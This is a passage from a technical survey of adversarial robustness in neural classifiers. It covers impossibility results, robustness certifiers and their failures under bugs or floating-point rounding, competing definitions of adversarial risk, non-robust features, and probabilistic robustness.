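Any CIFAR-10 image can be blended into any other in 32 steps of at most 8/255 per coordinate. If the two images have different labels, the label changes in at least one of those steps. The domain need not be connected, provided that its gaps are no wider than ε. For example, images stored with 8-bit values form a finite grid, but neighbouring grid points differ by only 1/255, so the argument holds for every budget of at least 1/255. It fails if the domain consists of clusters more than ε apart, because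 a classifier can then give each cluster its own label.

The argument also implies that γ(ε) is above zero for any non-constant classifier on a convex domain if D gives positive probability to every region of the domain. However small ε is, such a classifier gives different labels to some points u and v within ε/2 of each other. Every point z of the domain within ε/2 of u is then vulnerable. If z has the same label as u, then v has a different label and lies within ε of z. If z has any other label, u is such a point. So γ(ε) can be exactly zero only if D gives zero probability to the area around the decision boundary.

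The argument does not apply to functions with continuous outputs, because they can change gradually. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L times the distance that the input moves, so a perturbation within the budget ε changes the output by at most Lε at any input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a non-constant classifier cannot be Lipschitz, since its label jumps at the boundary. The scores from which it picks the label can still be Lipschitz. The walk from a to b also limits how stable a function with continuous outputs can be. If its value differs by 10 between two images that are 32 steps apart, at least one step changes it by at least 10/32, or about 0.31, so it cannot be globally robust with an output tolerance below that.

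### Exceptions, refusals and confidence

Because of this impossibility, Definition 1 allows exceptions for a share γ of inputs. Measuring that share requires a distribution, and a user cannot tell from the definition whether a given input is one of the exceptions.

A classifier can instead give no answer near its decision boundary. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, observe that "no useful classifier can be robust everywhere", so they check each output separately, using a test from Leino and colleagues. A network computes a score for each class and chooses the class with the highest. For every pair of classes i and j, the method calculates a constant L_ij that bounds how much the difference between their scores can change per unit of distance that the input moves. The output passes if the score of the chosen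 class j exceeds that of every other class i by more than ε·L_ij, because no perturbation of size ε or less can then change the choice.

If a system answers only when the test succeeds, any two accepted inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart under a norm distance, because the ε-balls around them have different labels and cannot overlap. With an exact test, the system would refuse exactly the vulnerable inputs, so its refusal rate would be γ. For the threshold classifier with ε = 0.1, it would refuse the 20% of inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. A test based on Lipschitz constants is conservative, so the system would refuse more inputs. An adversary can still cause a refusal, for example by moving an accepted input from 0.65 to 0.55, but it cannot obtain the other label.

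A third option is to demand stability only where the network is confident. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, turn the scores into numbers that sum to 1 with the softmax function and take the largest as the network's confidence. They compare two conditions for points x and y within distance ε:

- The asymmetric condition requires equal labels whenever the confidence at x exceeds a threshold τ.
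- The symmetric condition requires equal labels only if the confidence exceeds τ at both x and y.

Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60% confidence. At τ = 80%, this violates the asymmetric condition but not the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues argue that the symmetric condition suits systems that pass low-confidence cases to a person, because such a system would not act on the answer "cat".

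They also give a one-dimensional example in which the conditions differ. One class has score x and the other has score 0. Confidence reaches 75% at x = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for the first class and at x ≈ −1.10 for the second. The two confident regions are therefore about 2.20 apart, so the symmetric condition holds at τ = 75% for a budget of 1.5. The asymmetric condition fails because a perturbation of 1.5 moves the confident input 1.1 to −0.4, which has the other label.

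Both conditions depend on how the network scales its scores. Dividing all scores by 100 changes no label, but it brings every confidence closer to an even split. A network whose confidence never exceeds τ satisfies both conditions even if it is not stable at any input. So a proof of confidence-based robustness is informative only when reported with the share of real inputs on which the network's confidence exceeds τ.

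### How far proofs of global robustness reach

A verifier can prove robustness at one input by checking the ball around it, but proving global robustness requires comparing the network's outputs on all pairs of nearby inputs, and so tracking two computations at once. Athavale and colleagues report that earlier verifiers of confidence-based robustness had handled at most 15 ReLU units, while verifiers of local robustness handle thousands of neurons. Their tool, TwoSafe, bounds the difference between the two computations layer by layer, which gives tighter limits than bounding each computation separately and subtracting. If the limits are still too loose, TwoSafe splits the problem and repeats the process.

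The table shows the lowest tested threshold τ for which TwoSafe found a proof within two hours at ε = 0.001. The lowest threshold tested was 0.6.

| Task | Inputs | ReLU units | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising human activity | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

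The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. The asymmetric proof took 1.4 seconds for the activity network at τ = 0.6 but almost two hours for the smaller collision-avoidance network at τ = 0.7. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make other kinds of verification easier. The budget ε matters too. At ε = 0.01, on inputs that range from −1 to 1, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric condition for the activity network only at τ = 0.99. It proved the symmetric condition at τ = 0.9 and found a real counterexample to that condition at τ = 0.6.

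*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) verifies a condition on real-valued outputs that is closer to Definition 1. Within a given box of inputs, any two points at ℓ∞ distance at most ε must have outputs that differ by at most δ. The paper's tool, SABRE, first applies an existing verifier and then splits the problems that remain unresolved. SABRE resolved 319 of 817 problems, 115 in the first stage and 204 in the second. The largest network had 9,518 neurons, far more than any in TwoSafe's tests, and SABRE resolved 50 of its 156 problems.

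For the image networks, however, each box contained only images that differed from one starting image by at most 12/256 per pixel value, and the two compared points were at most 3/256 apart. A proof for such a box covers many pairs of images, but all are near-copies of a single picture. Verifiers that compare pairs of inputs, such as TwoSafe and SABRE, have thus covered a whole input space only for networks with hundreds of units. For larger networks, they have covered only small parts of the input space. A Lipschitz constant limits the change in the scores at every input, even for larger networks, but it does not by itself show how many inputs are vulnerable.

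### Bounding the vulnerable share from both sides

For networks of practical size, researchers therefore estimate γ(ε) from a test set. They can rarely compute ρ(x), but they can often enclose it. A successful attack that moves x by a distance a(x) proves that ρ(x) is at most a(x). A certificate, as Brau and colleagues use the term, is a radius c(x) within which the label provably cannot change, so ρ(x) is at least c(x). It follows that

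Pr[a(x) ≤ ε] ≤ γ(ε) ≤ Pr[c(x) < ε]

Attacks give the lower bound on the share of vulnerable inputs, and certificates give the upper bound. The value of a(x) is infinite when no attack succeeds, and c(x) is zero when no proof does.

The certificates that take the least computation come from Lipschitz constants. If the network's vector of scores is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·L for each unit that the input moves. The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which one score falls while the other rises equally fast. Dividing the highest score's lead over the second by √2·L therefore gives a certified radius, within which the label cannot change. With L = 1 and top scores of 5.0 and 3.6, this radius is about 0.99. Computing it takes a single run of the network but requires an upper bound on L. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives such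 a bound, but it is usually far too large, which makes the certified radius proportionally smaller. Brau and colleagues describe networks that avoid this by keeping every layer's constant at 1.

A complete verifier would close the gap between the bounds by proving robustness or producing a counterexample for every input. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the time required can grow exponentially with their size. Most verifiers are incomplete and sometimes return "unknown". *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of verifier can matter. On one network for handwritten digits, a fast verifier certified 14% of the inputs and a slower, more precise one certified 22%. Running the slower verifier only on inputs that the fast one had failed to certify raised the share to 36%, because the slower one did not finish its calculation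 for some inputs that the fast one could certify. It also cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes. At most 48% of the inputs were robust, so between 52% and 64% were not, whereas the slower verifier alone would have left a range from 52% to 78%.

In a test set of 1,000 points, an attack might change the label of 50, and a verifier might fail to certify 200, including those 50. The 800 certified points are certainly robust and 150 remain undecided, so the vulnerable share of the test set is between 5% and 20%.

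Conclusions about D must also account for sampling error. If the test points are independent draws from D, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points at the lower end and 1.3 at the upper end. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence range for γ(ε) of roughly 3.6% to 22.5%. A larger test set would reduce the sampling error, but only stronger attacks or more precise proofs can narrow the 15-percentage-point gap between the original lower and upper ends.

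If the verifier certifies all 1,000 points, γ may still be above zero. When a share γ of inputs is vulnerable, the probability of drawing no vulnerable point in 1,000 draws is (1 − γ)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound, γ ≈ 0.3%. For n points the bound is about 3/n, so showing that γ is below 0.01% requires certifying all of about 30,000 points. If attacks fail on all 1,000 points but the points aren't certified, there is no upper bound on γ, because the attacks may have missed vulnerable points.

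Bastani and colleagues retrained a network on adversarial examples from the attack of Szegedy and colleagues. The new network was more robust than the original when measured with that attack, but not when measured with their own linear-programming search. A drop in an attack's success rate can therefore mean that the network has adapted to that attack while the true share of vulnerable inputs has not changed.

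### Certificates that fail

The upper bound can be wrong if the program that computes it has a bug. Tobler and colleagues found one in the code that Leino and colleagues had published for calculating Lipschitz constants. They trained a digit classifier with no protection against attacks, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. These changes cancel, so the network still computed practically the same function, but the code computed constants that were much too small. It reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and certified for an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the 10,000 images, all of them certified. This proved that the vulnerable share was above 86%, although the certificates implied that it was below 2%. In response, they wrote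 a certifier whose code a computer has checked against a formal statement of robustness.

A correct proof of robustness may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Most verifiers analyse a network that calculates with real numbers, but computers round, so the result of a sum can depend on the precision and on the order of the terms. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built such sums into a digit classifier as hidden switches. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Other versions depended on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. All eight verifiers they tested missed both the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches,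 though that order switch never went off in the eight computing environments they tried.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how often rounding makes Lipschitz certificates false. For three normally trained image classifiers, he found inputs with false certificates only at perturbation budgets between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the ℓ2 budgets normally used to test these models, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

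Murray then deliberately altered the weights, adding a million to every unit of the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. This leaves the scores almost unchanged in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the larger values produce larger rounding errors, which the subtraction does not remove. Accuracy on handwritten digits stayed at 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the budget that received a different label. Similar changes to the other two models produced 204 false certificates for pictures of clothing and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images. These are minimum counts, because the search could have missed some.

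Rounding is therefore a minor concern for users who train their own network, but a serious one when the network comes from an untrusted source. Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead between the scores, enough to cover the greatest possible rounding error anywhere in the ball. The new certifier rejected every certificate that he had refuted and, except on CIFAR-10, still certified nearly as many images. The order of addition is harder to deal with. If it varies from run to run, the same input can produce different outputs, so the deployed network is no longer a single function f and Definition 1 cannot apply to it.

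### One network or a training method

γ describes one trained network. Repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data, can give a very different value. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks of the same design on handwritten digits and stopped each once it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran a leading verifier on 100 test images per network, with up to five minutes for each image. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.057 points.

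With 100 images, sampling error has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so it cannot explain this spread. The evidence is weaker for Le and Cao's second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, where the standard deviation reached 11.8 points at one budget but was between 4.9 and 6.3 at the other five. They call the work preliminary. Their figures count only certified images, so a low figure can mean that many images are vulnerable or that the verifier ran out of time on many robust ones.

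Even so, the spread raises doubts about published comparisons. Le and Cao looked at eleven papers that reported improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points, none with a confidence interval. If each method was trained only once, a gain of that size could be due to the seed.

Choosing the best of several networks also weakens the confidence bound. Suppose a developer trains ten networks, tests all of them on the same 1,000 points and keeps one for which the verifier certified every point. Any of the ten could pass by luck, so the developer can allow each network an error probability of only 0.5% to keep the total at 5%. Solving (1 − γ)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.005 then gives an upper bound on γ of about 0.53% instead of 0.3%. If the developer then tests the chosen network on 1,000 fresh points and the verifier certifies all of them, the bound returns to 0.3%.

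## A changed prediction and a wrong prediction

Definition 1 compares f(x') with f(x) without using the true label of either point. As Wang, Webb and Rainforth point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), a network that always makes the same incorrect prediction passes this kind of test. Other definitions compare the classifier's prediction with a true label, and a classifier can be perfectly robust under one of these definitions and completely vulnerable under another.

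### Three tests for a successful attack

Let h be a classifier and c the function that gives the true label of every input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the existing definitions by what they compare h(x') with. In each case the risk is the probability of drawing an input x that the adversary can attack successfully:

- Prediction-change risk compares h(x') with the classifier's answer to the original input: Pr[there exists x' such that dist(x, x') ≤ ε and h(x') ≠ h(x)].
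- Corrupted-instance risk compares it with the true label of the original input: Pr[there exists x' such that dist(x, x') ≤ ε and h(x') ≠ c(x)].
- Error-region risk compares it with the true label of the altered input: Pr[there exists x' such that dist(x, x') ≤ ε and h(x') ≠ c(x')].

The error region is the set of inputs that h misclassifies, so the last of these is the probability of drawing an input that the adversary can perturb into that set.

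Definition 1 is a prediction-change definition. For a classifier with outputs 0 and 1 and an output tolerance of δ = 1, the exact share of vulnerable inputs is the prediction-change risk. For real-valued functions, Definition 1 counts a change only if the output differs by at least δ. Accuracy under attack equals 1 minus the corrupted-instance risk, so it belongs to the corrupted-instance family. With a budget of zero, the prediction-change risk is zero and the other two risks equal the ordinary error.

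The earlier threshold example shows how much the three can differ. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let ε = 0.1, and let the true label be 0 for x < 0.5 and 1 for x ≥ 0.5.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0.5, like the truth | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Switches at 0.6 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Always answers 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
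| Always gives the wrong label | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The prediction-change risk is lowest for the classifier that ignores its input, and only the error-region risk is zero for the perfect one.

Diochnos and colleagues also mention a stricter test from Suggala and colleagues, which requires h(x') to differ from both c(x) and c(x'). They treat it as a hybrid and do not pursue it.

### When the tests agree

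Two assumptions, which Diochnos and colleagues call initial correctness and truth proximity, make the three risks equal. Initial correctness means that the classifier is right on the original points, so h(x) = c(x). This makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance conditions identical. Truth proximity means that small perturbations preserve the true label, so c(x') = c(x) for every x' within the budget. This makes the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions identical.

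If an assumption fails for only a few inputs, the risks differ only slightly. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance conditions can disagree only at inputs that h misclassifies, so these two risks differ by at most the ordinary error. For the conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, this bound is about 5 percentage points. The corrupted-instance and error-region risks differ by at most the share of inputs whose true label can change within the budget.

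Initial correctness fails for any classifier with errors, and the last two rows of the table are extreme cases. Truth proximity fails when the budget is large enough to turn one kind of object into another. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. A classifier that still predicts "3" passes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests, but its prediction is now wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had earlier used the name invariance-based adversarial examples for such images, whose true label changes while the prediction stays the same.

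Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier with a certificate for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. For 87% of test images, the classifier provably gives every image within that budget the original's correct label, so its corrupted-instance risk on the test set is at most 13%. They then tried to change the labels people gave to 100 test digits, within the same budget. Their program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the test image towards it. They counted a success when more than 70% of the people they asked agreed on a new label. The program succeeded for 37% of the digits, and altering the images by hand succeeded for 88%. The classifier's labels matched the human labels on 60% of the program's images and on only 12% of those made by hand.

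A low score like this was unavoidable. If c(x') differs from c(x), then h(x') cannot equal both, so every classifier fails either the corrupted-instance or the error-region test at x. The two risks therefore add up to at least the share of inputs whose true label can change. If that share is 88% and the corrupted-instance risk is at most 13%, the error-region risk is at least 75%. Better training cannot help at this budget, because the certificate guarantees that the classifier keeps predicting the original label even where the true label has changed.

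The budget of 0.4 is unusually large, about 13 times the 8/255 common for CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.3, altering the digits by hand changed the label people gave to only 26% of them. No fixed budget suits every image, because some digits may need a much larger change than others before people read them differently. A change of ℓ2 length 19 can turn a photograph of a goldfinch into a picture of a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird easy to recognise.

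A better distance would solve the problem if every image with the same label as x were closer to x than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task. With that distance and one labelled example of each class, a program could classify every new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

### Monotone conjunctions

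Diochnos and colleagues compared the tests on a problem where they could calculate the risks. The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits that differ. The true function c and the classifier h are both monotone conjunctions, which return 1 if the bits at certain positions are all 1, and 0 otherwise. The positions may be different for c and h.

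Suppose that h has a list of 10 bits and the adversary may flip 2. The listed bits form 1,024 equally likely patterns. One of them is all ones, and flipping any of its bits changes the output from 1 to 0. Another 10 patterns contain a single zero and 45 contain two, and for these the adversary can change the output from 0 to 1. The prediction-change risk is therefore 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. For a list of k bits and a budget of ε ≥ 1 flips, the formula is

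2⁻ᵏ · (C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, ε))

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k bits. The formula does not involve c. If h equals c, the error-region risk is zero at every budget, because there is no misclassified input for the adversary to reach, while the corrupted-instance risk is also 5.5%.

A classifier that always answers 0 reverses these results. It misclassifies only the all-ones pattern, and its answer never changes, so its corrupted-instance risk is 1/1,024 at any budget. Its error-region risk with 2 flips is 56/1,024, because 56 patterns are within 2 flips of all ones, where the true label is 1. Choosing the classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk would therefore mean choosing a constant over the true function. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that this happens for every monotone conjunction with a budget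 of one flip.

In the same problem, the two definitions also give different average distances that an adversary has to cover. The prediction-change distance is the mean minimal perturbation from the previous section, and it equals k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ bits. On average, half of the k listed bits are zeros that the adversary has to flip. The 2⁻ᵏ term covers the all-ones pattern, where the adversary has to flip one bit instead of none. A classifier with 50 listed bits therefore has a prediction-change robustness of about 25 bits.

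Now let the true list have only 5 bits. The adversary can make h wrong by setting those 5 bits to 1, which makes the true label 1, and ensuring that some other bit on the classifier's list is 0. This takes at most 6 flips and about 2.5 on average, since about half of the 5 bits are already 1 and the classifier's longer list almost always contains another 0. The prediction-change robustness is therefore ten times the average number of flips needed to make the classifier wrong. Using the original labels hardly reduces this gap, since the corrupted-instance robustness is still about 24 bits.

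FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm, produces classifiers of this kind. It starts with all the bits on its list and removes those that are 0 in any training example with the label 1. Diochnos and colleagues ran it on strings of 100 bits with 7,232 training examples, 500 times for each length of the true list. When the true list had 20 or more bits, examples with the label 1 were so rare that the training sets almost never contained one, and FIND-S kept all 100 bits. Its prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness were both about 50 bits, while its error-region robustness was about half the length of the true list, or 10 bits for a list of 20. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference, because the classifiers were wrong on fewer than one input in 10,000.

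The gap depends on the algorithm. A second algorithm, which searches among lists of at most 8 bits, gave nearly equal values for all three measures when the true list had 20 or more bits. Its lists were shorter than the true ones, so making the classifier output 1 was also the easiest way to make it wrong.

### What each test requires

Anyone with access to the classifier can apply the prediction-change test to unlabelled inputs. The test also makes sense for functions that have no correct output, such as the features of Garg and colleagues.

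The corrupted-instance test needs the label of each original input, which a labelled test set supplies. It also works when the label is not a function of the input, for instance because people disagree about how to label an image. Wang and colleagues choose this test because they want to measure errors, which rules out prediction change, and because they consider the error-region condition "typically not measurable".

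The error-region test needs the true label of every point the adversary could reach. For bit strings, one could in principle ask an expert about each point, but for real-valued inputs there are infinitely many points, and some images within reach may show nothing a person could name. Tramèr and colleagues therefore allow a separate answer for inputs without a label, and they had to ask people about every altered digit.

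Diochnos and colleagues nevertheless use the error-region definition by default. They separate what a risk means from how to estimate it. The other two tests can serve as approximations, but only the error-region test guarantees that a successful attack produces a misclassified input. Their limits on the robustness of any imperfect classifier of uniform bit strings also use this definition.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, have the same preference but use different names for the definitions. Their "exact in the ball" risk is the error-region risk, because h must equal c at every point of the ball around x. Their "constant in the ball" risk is the corrupted-instance risk, even though its name suggests prediction change. It requires h to equal the true label of x throughout the ball.

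The strongest example is the parity function, which returns 1 if the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping any of these bits changes the true label, so with a budget of one flip, the true function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100%. A classifier that always answers 0 has a risk of only 50% on uniformly random bit strings. Once the budget is large enough, a constant function always has the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk, whereas the true function has the lowest exact-in-the-ball risk at every budget.

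The exact version is much harder to learn from data. Suppose that the first two bits of every input are equal, and that the true label is either the first bit or the second. No amount of data can show which, and for ordinary accuracy it does not matter. But if an adversary flips one of the two bits, the two possible labels differ, so any classifier is wrong under one of the two possibilities. Its error-region risks under the two possibilities therefore add up to at least 100%, and one of them is at least 50%. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to show that, without assumptions about the distribution, no algorithm can robustly learn a class of functions on bit strings from random examples, unless the class contains a single function or just two that disagree everywhere. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* contrasts this with earlier work by Montasser and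 colleagues, who obtained guarantees without such assumptions for the constant-in-the-ball version.

The same text recommends choosing the definition of risk to suit the problem. Boats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are far apart, so no small perturbation turns one into the other, and the constant-in-the-ball risk is suitable. The exact-in-the-ball risk is more relevant for handwritten digits, since a few strokes can turn some of them into an eight.

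A 2026 comparison, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, gives all three tests a loss function and a minimal distance. It calls a perturbation relevant if it changes the true label and irrelevant if it does not, and it works mainly with the first two tests because true labels of altered inputs are rarely available. Its central formula connects these two for a specified perturbation of each input, not a worst case over a ball. Let A be the ordinary accuracy, S the probability that the prediction stays the same, and R the probability that the prediction after the perturbation is the true label of the original. Then

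R = A·S + (1 − A)(1 − S)

With two labels, a prediction is right after the perturbation if it was right and stayed the same, or was wrong and changed. If A and S are both 90%, R is 82%. The formula implies that when S is below one half, a more accurate classifier has a lower R, because the perturbation changes most of its correct predictions.

The theorem assumes only that all classes are equally common, both in the data and among the predictions, but multiplying the probabilities also requires stability to be independent of correctness. With the same A and S, R would be 100% if the perturbation changed exactly the wrong predictions and 80% if it changed only right ones. With more than two classes, a wrong prediction can also change to another wrong one. An adversary who wants errors would never correct a wrong prediction, so the formula describes noise that doesn't depend on the labels better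 than it describes an attack.

### Features that predict the label

Labels can also enter the definition of a robust feature. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as Garg and colleagues do, but they then ask how well it predicts a label y, which is −1 or 1. They shift and scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is its average agreement with the label, and its robust usefulness is the same average after an adversary has done its worst:

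U(f) = E[y·f(x)]  and  U_ε(f) = E[inf y·f(x')]

The infimum is over all x' within distance ε of x. A feature is useful if U(f) is positive and robustly useful if U_ε(f) is positive too. It is a useful, non-robust feature if U(f) is clearly above zero but U_ε(f) is negative, so an adversary can make it point to the wrong label on average.

Zhao's model from the first section contains both kinds. The strong measurement and the average of the noisy ones, once scaled to variance 1, both have a usefulness of about 1. The adversary can reduce the usefulness of the strong measurement only to about 0.8, but can reduce that of the average to about −1.

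Garg and colleagues do not require usefulness, so they would accept average brightness even for telling cats from dogs. The two approaches are still connected. If no perturbation within the budget can change f by δ or more, then U_ε(f) is at least U(f) − δ, so a stable feature whose usefulness exceeds δ is robustly useful. The reverse does not hold. If an adversary can always reduce a feature from 1 to 0.4 when the label is 1, and raise it from −1 to −0.4 when the label is −1, the feature is still robustly useful, but every input is vulnerable at δ = 0.5.

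Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they rely on useful, non-robust features, which are real patterns in the data that people do not notice. To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, these images look unaltered but mislabelled. A new network trained only on them still correctly classified 63.3% of the original test images, which had their true labels, compared with 10% for guessing.

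In a stricter version, they relabelled by a fixed rule, giving every picture of one class the label of the next. A network that learned the visible shapes would be systematically wrong on the test set. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy there, so it must have learned something else from the perturbations. This supports a stronger claim than the formal definition does. A robust feature combined with a useless but easily altered quantity can also meet the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, but a network trained on perturbations of that quantity would have learned nothing that works on the test set.

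Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Accuracy, averaged over the classes, was well above chance in all five. On tissue slides it was 59.24%, where chance is 11%. They also trained networks on adversarial examples with correct labels, which discourages the networks from using non-robust features. On tissue slides this lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on images with blur, noise and similar defects. Whether a non-robust feature is worth using therefore depends on how closely the images the network will classify resemble its training data.

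### Adversarial examples that use no such feature

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could also have other causes, and cited a construction by Nakkiran. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how common examples with these other causes are. They call an adversarial example a bug if it exploits a peculiarity of one trained network instead of a predictive pattern in the data.

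Their method relies on the observation that networks of the same design tend to learn similar decision boundaries, even when trained from different random seeds. For each network under attack, they trained four more and averaged their outputs. They then measured how much this average changed between the original image and the altered one, as a fraction of the typical difference between real images of the two classes. The score is near 1 if the other networks also classify the altered image as a different class, and near 0 if the attack changed only the target's prediction.

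For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 23.1% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.01 and 64.3% scored below 0.1. At 8/255, almost none did. Attacks with small budgets therefore mostly exploit bugs, while attacks with larger budgets nearly always exploit predictive features. For a network trained on adversarial examples, 36.6% still scored below 0.1 at 8/255, and the share fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. The share of bugs depends on the cut-off, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds of adversarial example. The method would also fail for network designs whose decision boundaries vary a lot from seed to seed.

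When they repeated the relabelling experiment with adversarial examples made to fool one network but not the others, the new networks reached only 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, close to guessing. Ordinary adversarial examples had given 62.0% and 33.4%. This supports the distinction and limits the conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues, since only some adversarial examples carry useful features.

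A related dispute concerns images built to contain only robust features. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set of such images by altering random images until a robust network responded to them as it did to the original images. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way had 21.85% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 0%, and training on adversarial examples gave 70.90%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether non-robust features are useful in the same sense as natural ones. According to Crawford and colleagues, it also took the remaining gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust.

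Crawford and colleagues found that bugs did not explain the gap. In their version, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, most successful attacks on the network trained on "robust" images exploited predictive features, and only 9.6% scored below 0.1. The network had apparently learned non-robust features again from images meant to exclude them.

Definition 1 counts an input as vulnerable whatever the cause, so it does not distinguish bugs from other adversarial examples, although bugs are much more fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to altered images. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the adversary's label, while 85.7% of examples made to fool a single network went back to the original image's label.

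## Probability over inputs and probability over perturbations

In Definition 1, only the input x is random, and one harmful point in its ε-ball is enough to make it vulnerable. A γ of 5% therefore limits how often a random input is vulnerable, but it does not limit how often a random perturbation of a vulnerable input would succeed. A separate line of work measures the second probability, usually under the name probabilistic robustness.

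### The definitions in one notation

Let v be a perturbation and P a distribution over perturbations of size at most ε, such as the uniform distribution over the ε-ball. Let A(x, v) be the event that |f(x + v) − f(x)| ≥ δ, which means that v is a successful attack on x. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, fix the input and measure the probability that a random perturbation succeeds:

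β(x) = Pr_{v ~ P}[A(x, v)]

The probabilistic robustness of f at x is 1 − β(x). In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count only the inputs at which β(x), the share of successful perturbations, exceeds a small tolerance κ. They compare predictions with the true label of x, so theirs is a corrupted-instance definition, but the same idea works for changed predictions. One can also average β(x) over the inputs. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) lists 1 minus this average as "total statistical robustness".

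The last column of the table applies each definition to the earlier classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5, with x uniform between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and uniformly random perturbations.

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of vulnerable inputs | Pr_x[there exists v such that A(x, v)] | 20% |
| Failure probability at one input | β(x) = Pr_v[A(x, v)] | 25% at x = 0.45 |
| Average failure probability | Pr_{x, v}[A(x, v)] | 5% |
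| Share of inputs above a tolerance of κ = 10% | Pr_x[β(x) > κ] | 16% |

An input at distance t from the threshold, with t below 0.1, has β(x) = (0.1 − t)/0.2. This exceeds 10% when t is below 0.08, so 16% of inputs are above κ = 10%. At κ = 1% the share is 19.6%, close to the share of vulnerable inputs. Neither the average nor the share above κ can exceed the share of vulnerable inputs, because β(x) is zero wherever no perturbation succeeds. As κ shrinks to zero, the share above κ approaches the share of vulnerable inputs, excluding those whose successful perturbations have probability zero under P.

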